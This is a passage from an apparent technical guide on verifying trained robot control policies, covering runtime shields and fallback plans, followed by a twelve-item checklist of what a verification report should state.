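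The operator also needs a plan for when the monitor raises an alarm, such as driving more slowly or returning to an older controller. Gros and colleagues mention *runtime shields*, which can change a controller's command before it reaches the machine. The analyst has to include any shield or fallback in the simulation, just like a filter for unavailable actions.

### A checklist for the verification report

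*Physical AI* cites earlier work that found inadequate reporting of trial counts, initial conditions, success criteria, uncertainty and failure modes in robot learning. A report on a trained policy should include these and several other items:

1. **Controller:** a checksum of the weights, the scaling of the inputs, any filter or shield on the actions, any memory, and the control rate.
2. **Model:** the exact version, every probability in it, and the measurement or assumption behind each one.
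3. **Start states:** the states tested, including velocities, or the distribution from which the program drew them.
4. **Property:** the formula, the step limit, and how the program counts runs that stall or reach the limit.
5. **Other agents and sensors:** whether the other agents act at random, according to data or in the worst possible way, and which sensor errors the model includes.
6. **Sampling:** the number of runs with each outcome, the random seeds, the statistical method, ε and κ, and whether the analyst fixed the number of runs in advance.
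7. **Selection:** how many cells, networks and earlier attempts the analyst tested, and whether the final estimate comes from fresh runs.
8. **Training:** the results of all training runs, including failed ones, if the report makes any claim about the method.
9. **Other conditions:** the results of stress tests and parameter ranges, and any allowance α with the reason for its size.
10. **Real trials:** their number and order, who judged success, and what changed between trials.
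11. **Records:** the outcome of every run, traces of typical failures, and a check that a sample of the successes are real.
12. **Use:** the conditions in which the claim applies, what the operator will monitor, and which changes require a new check.
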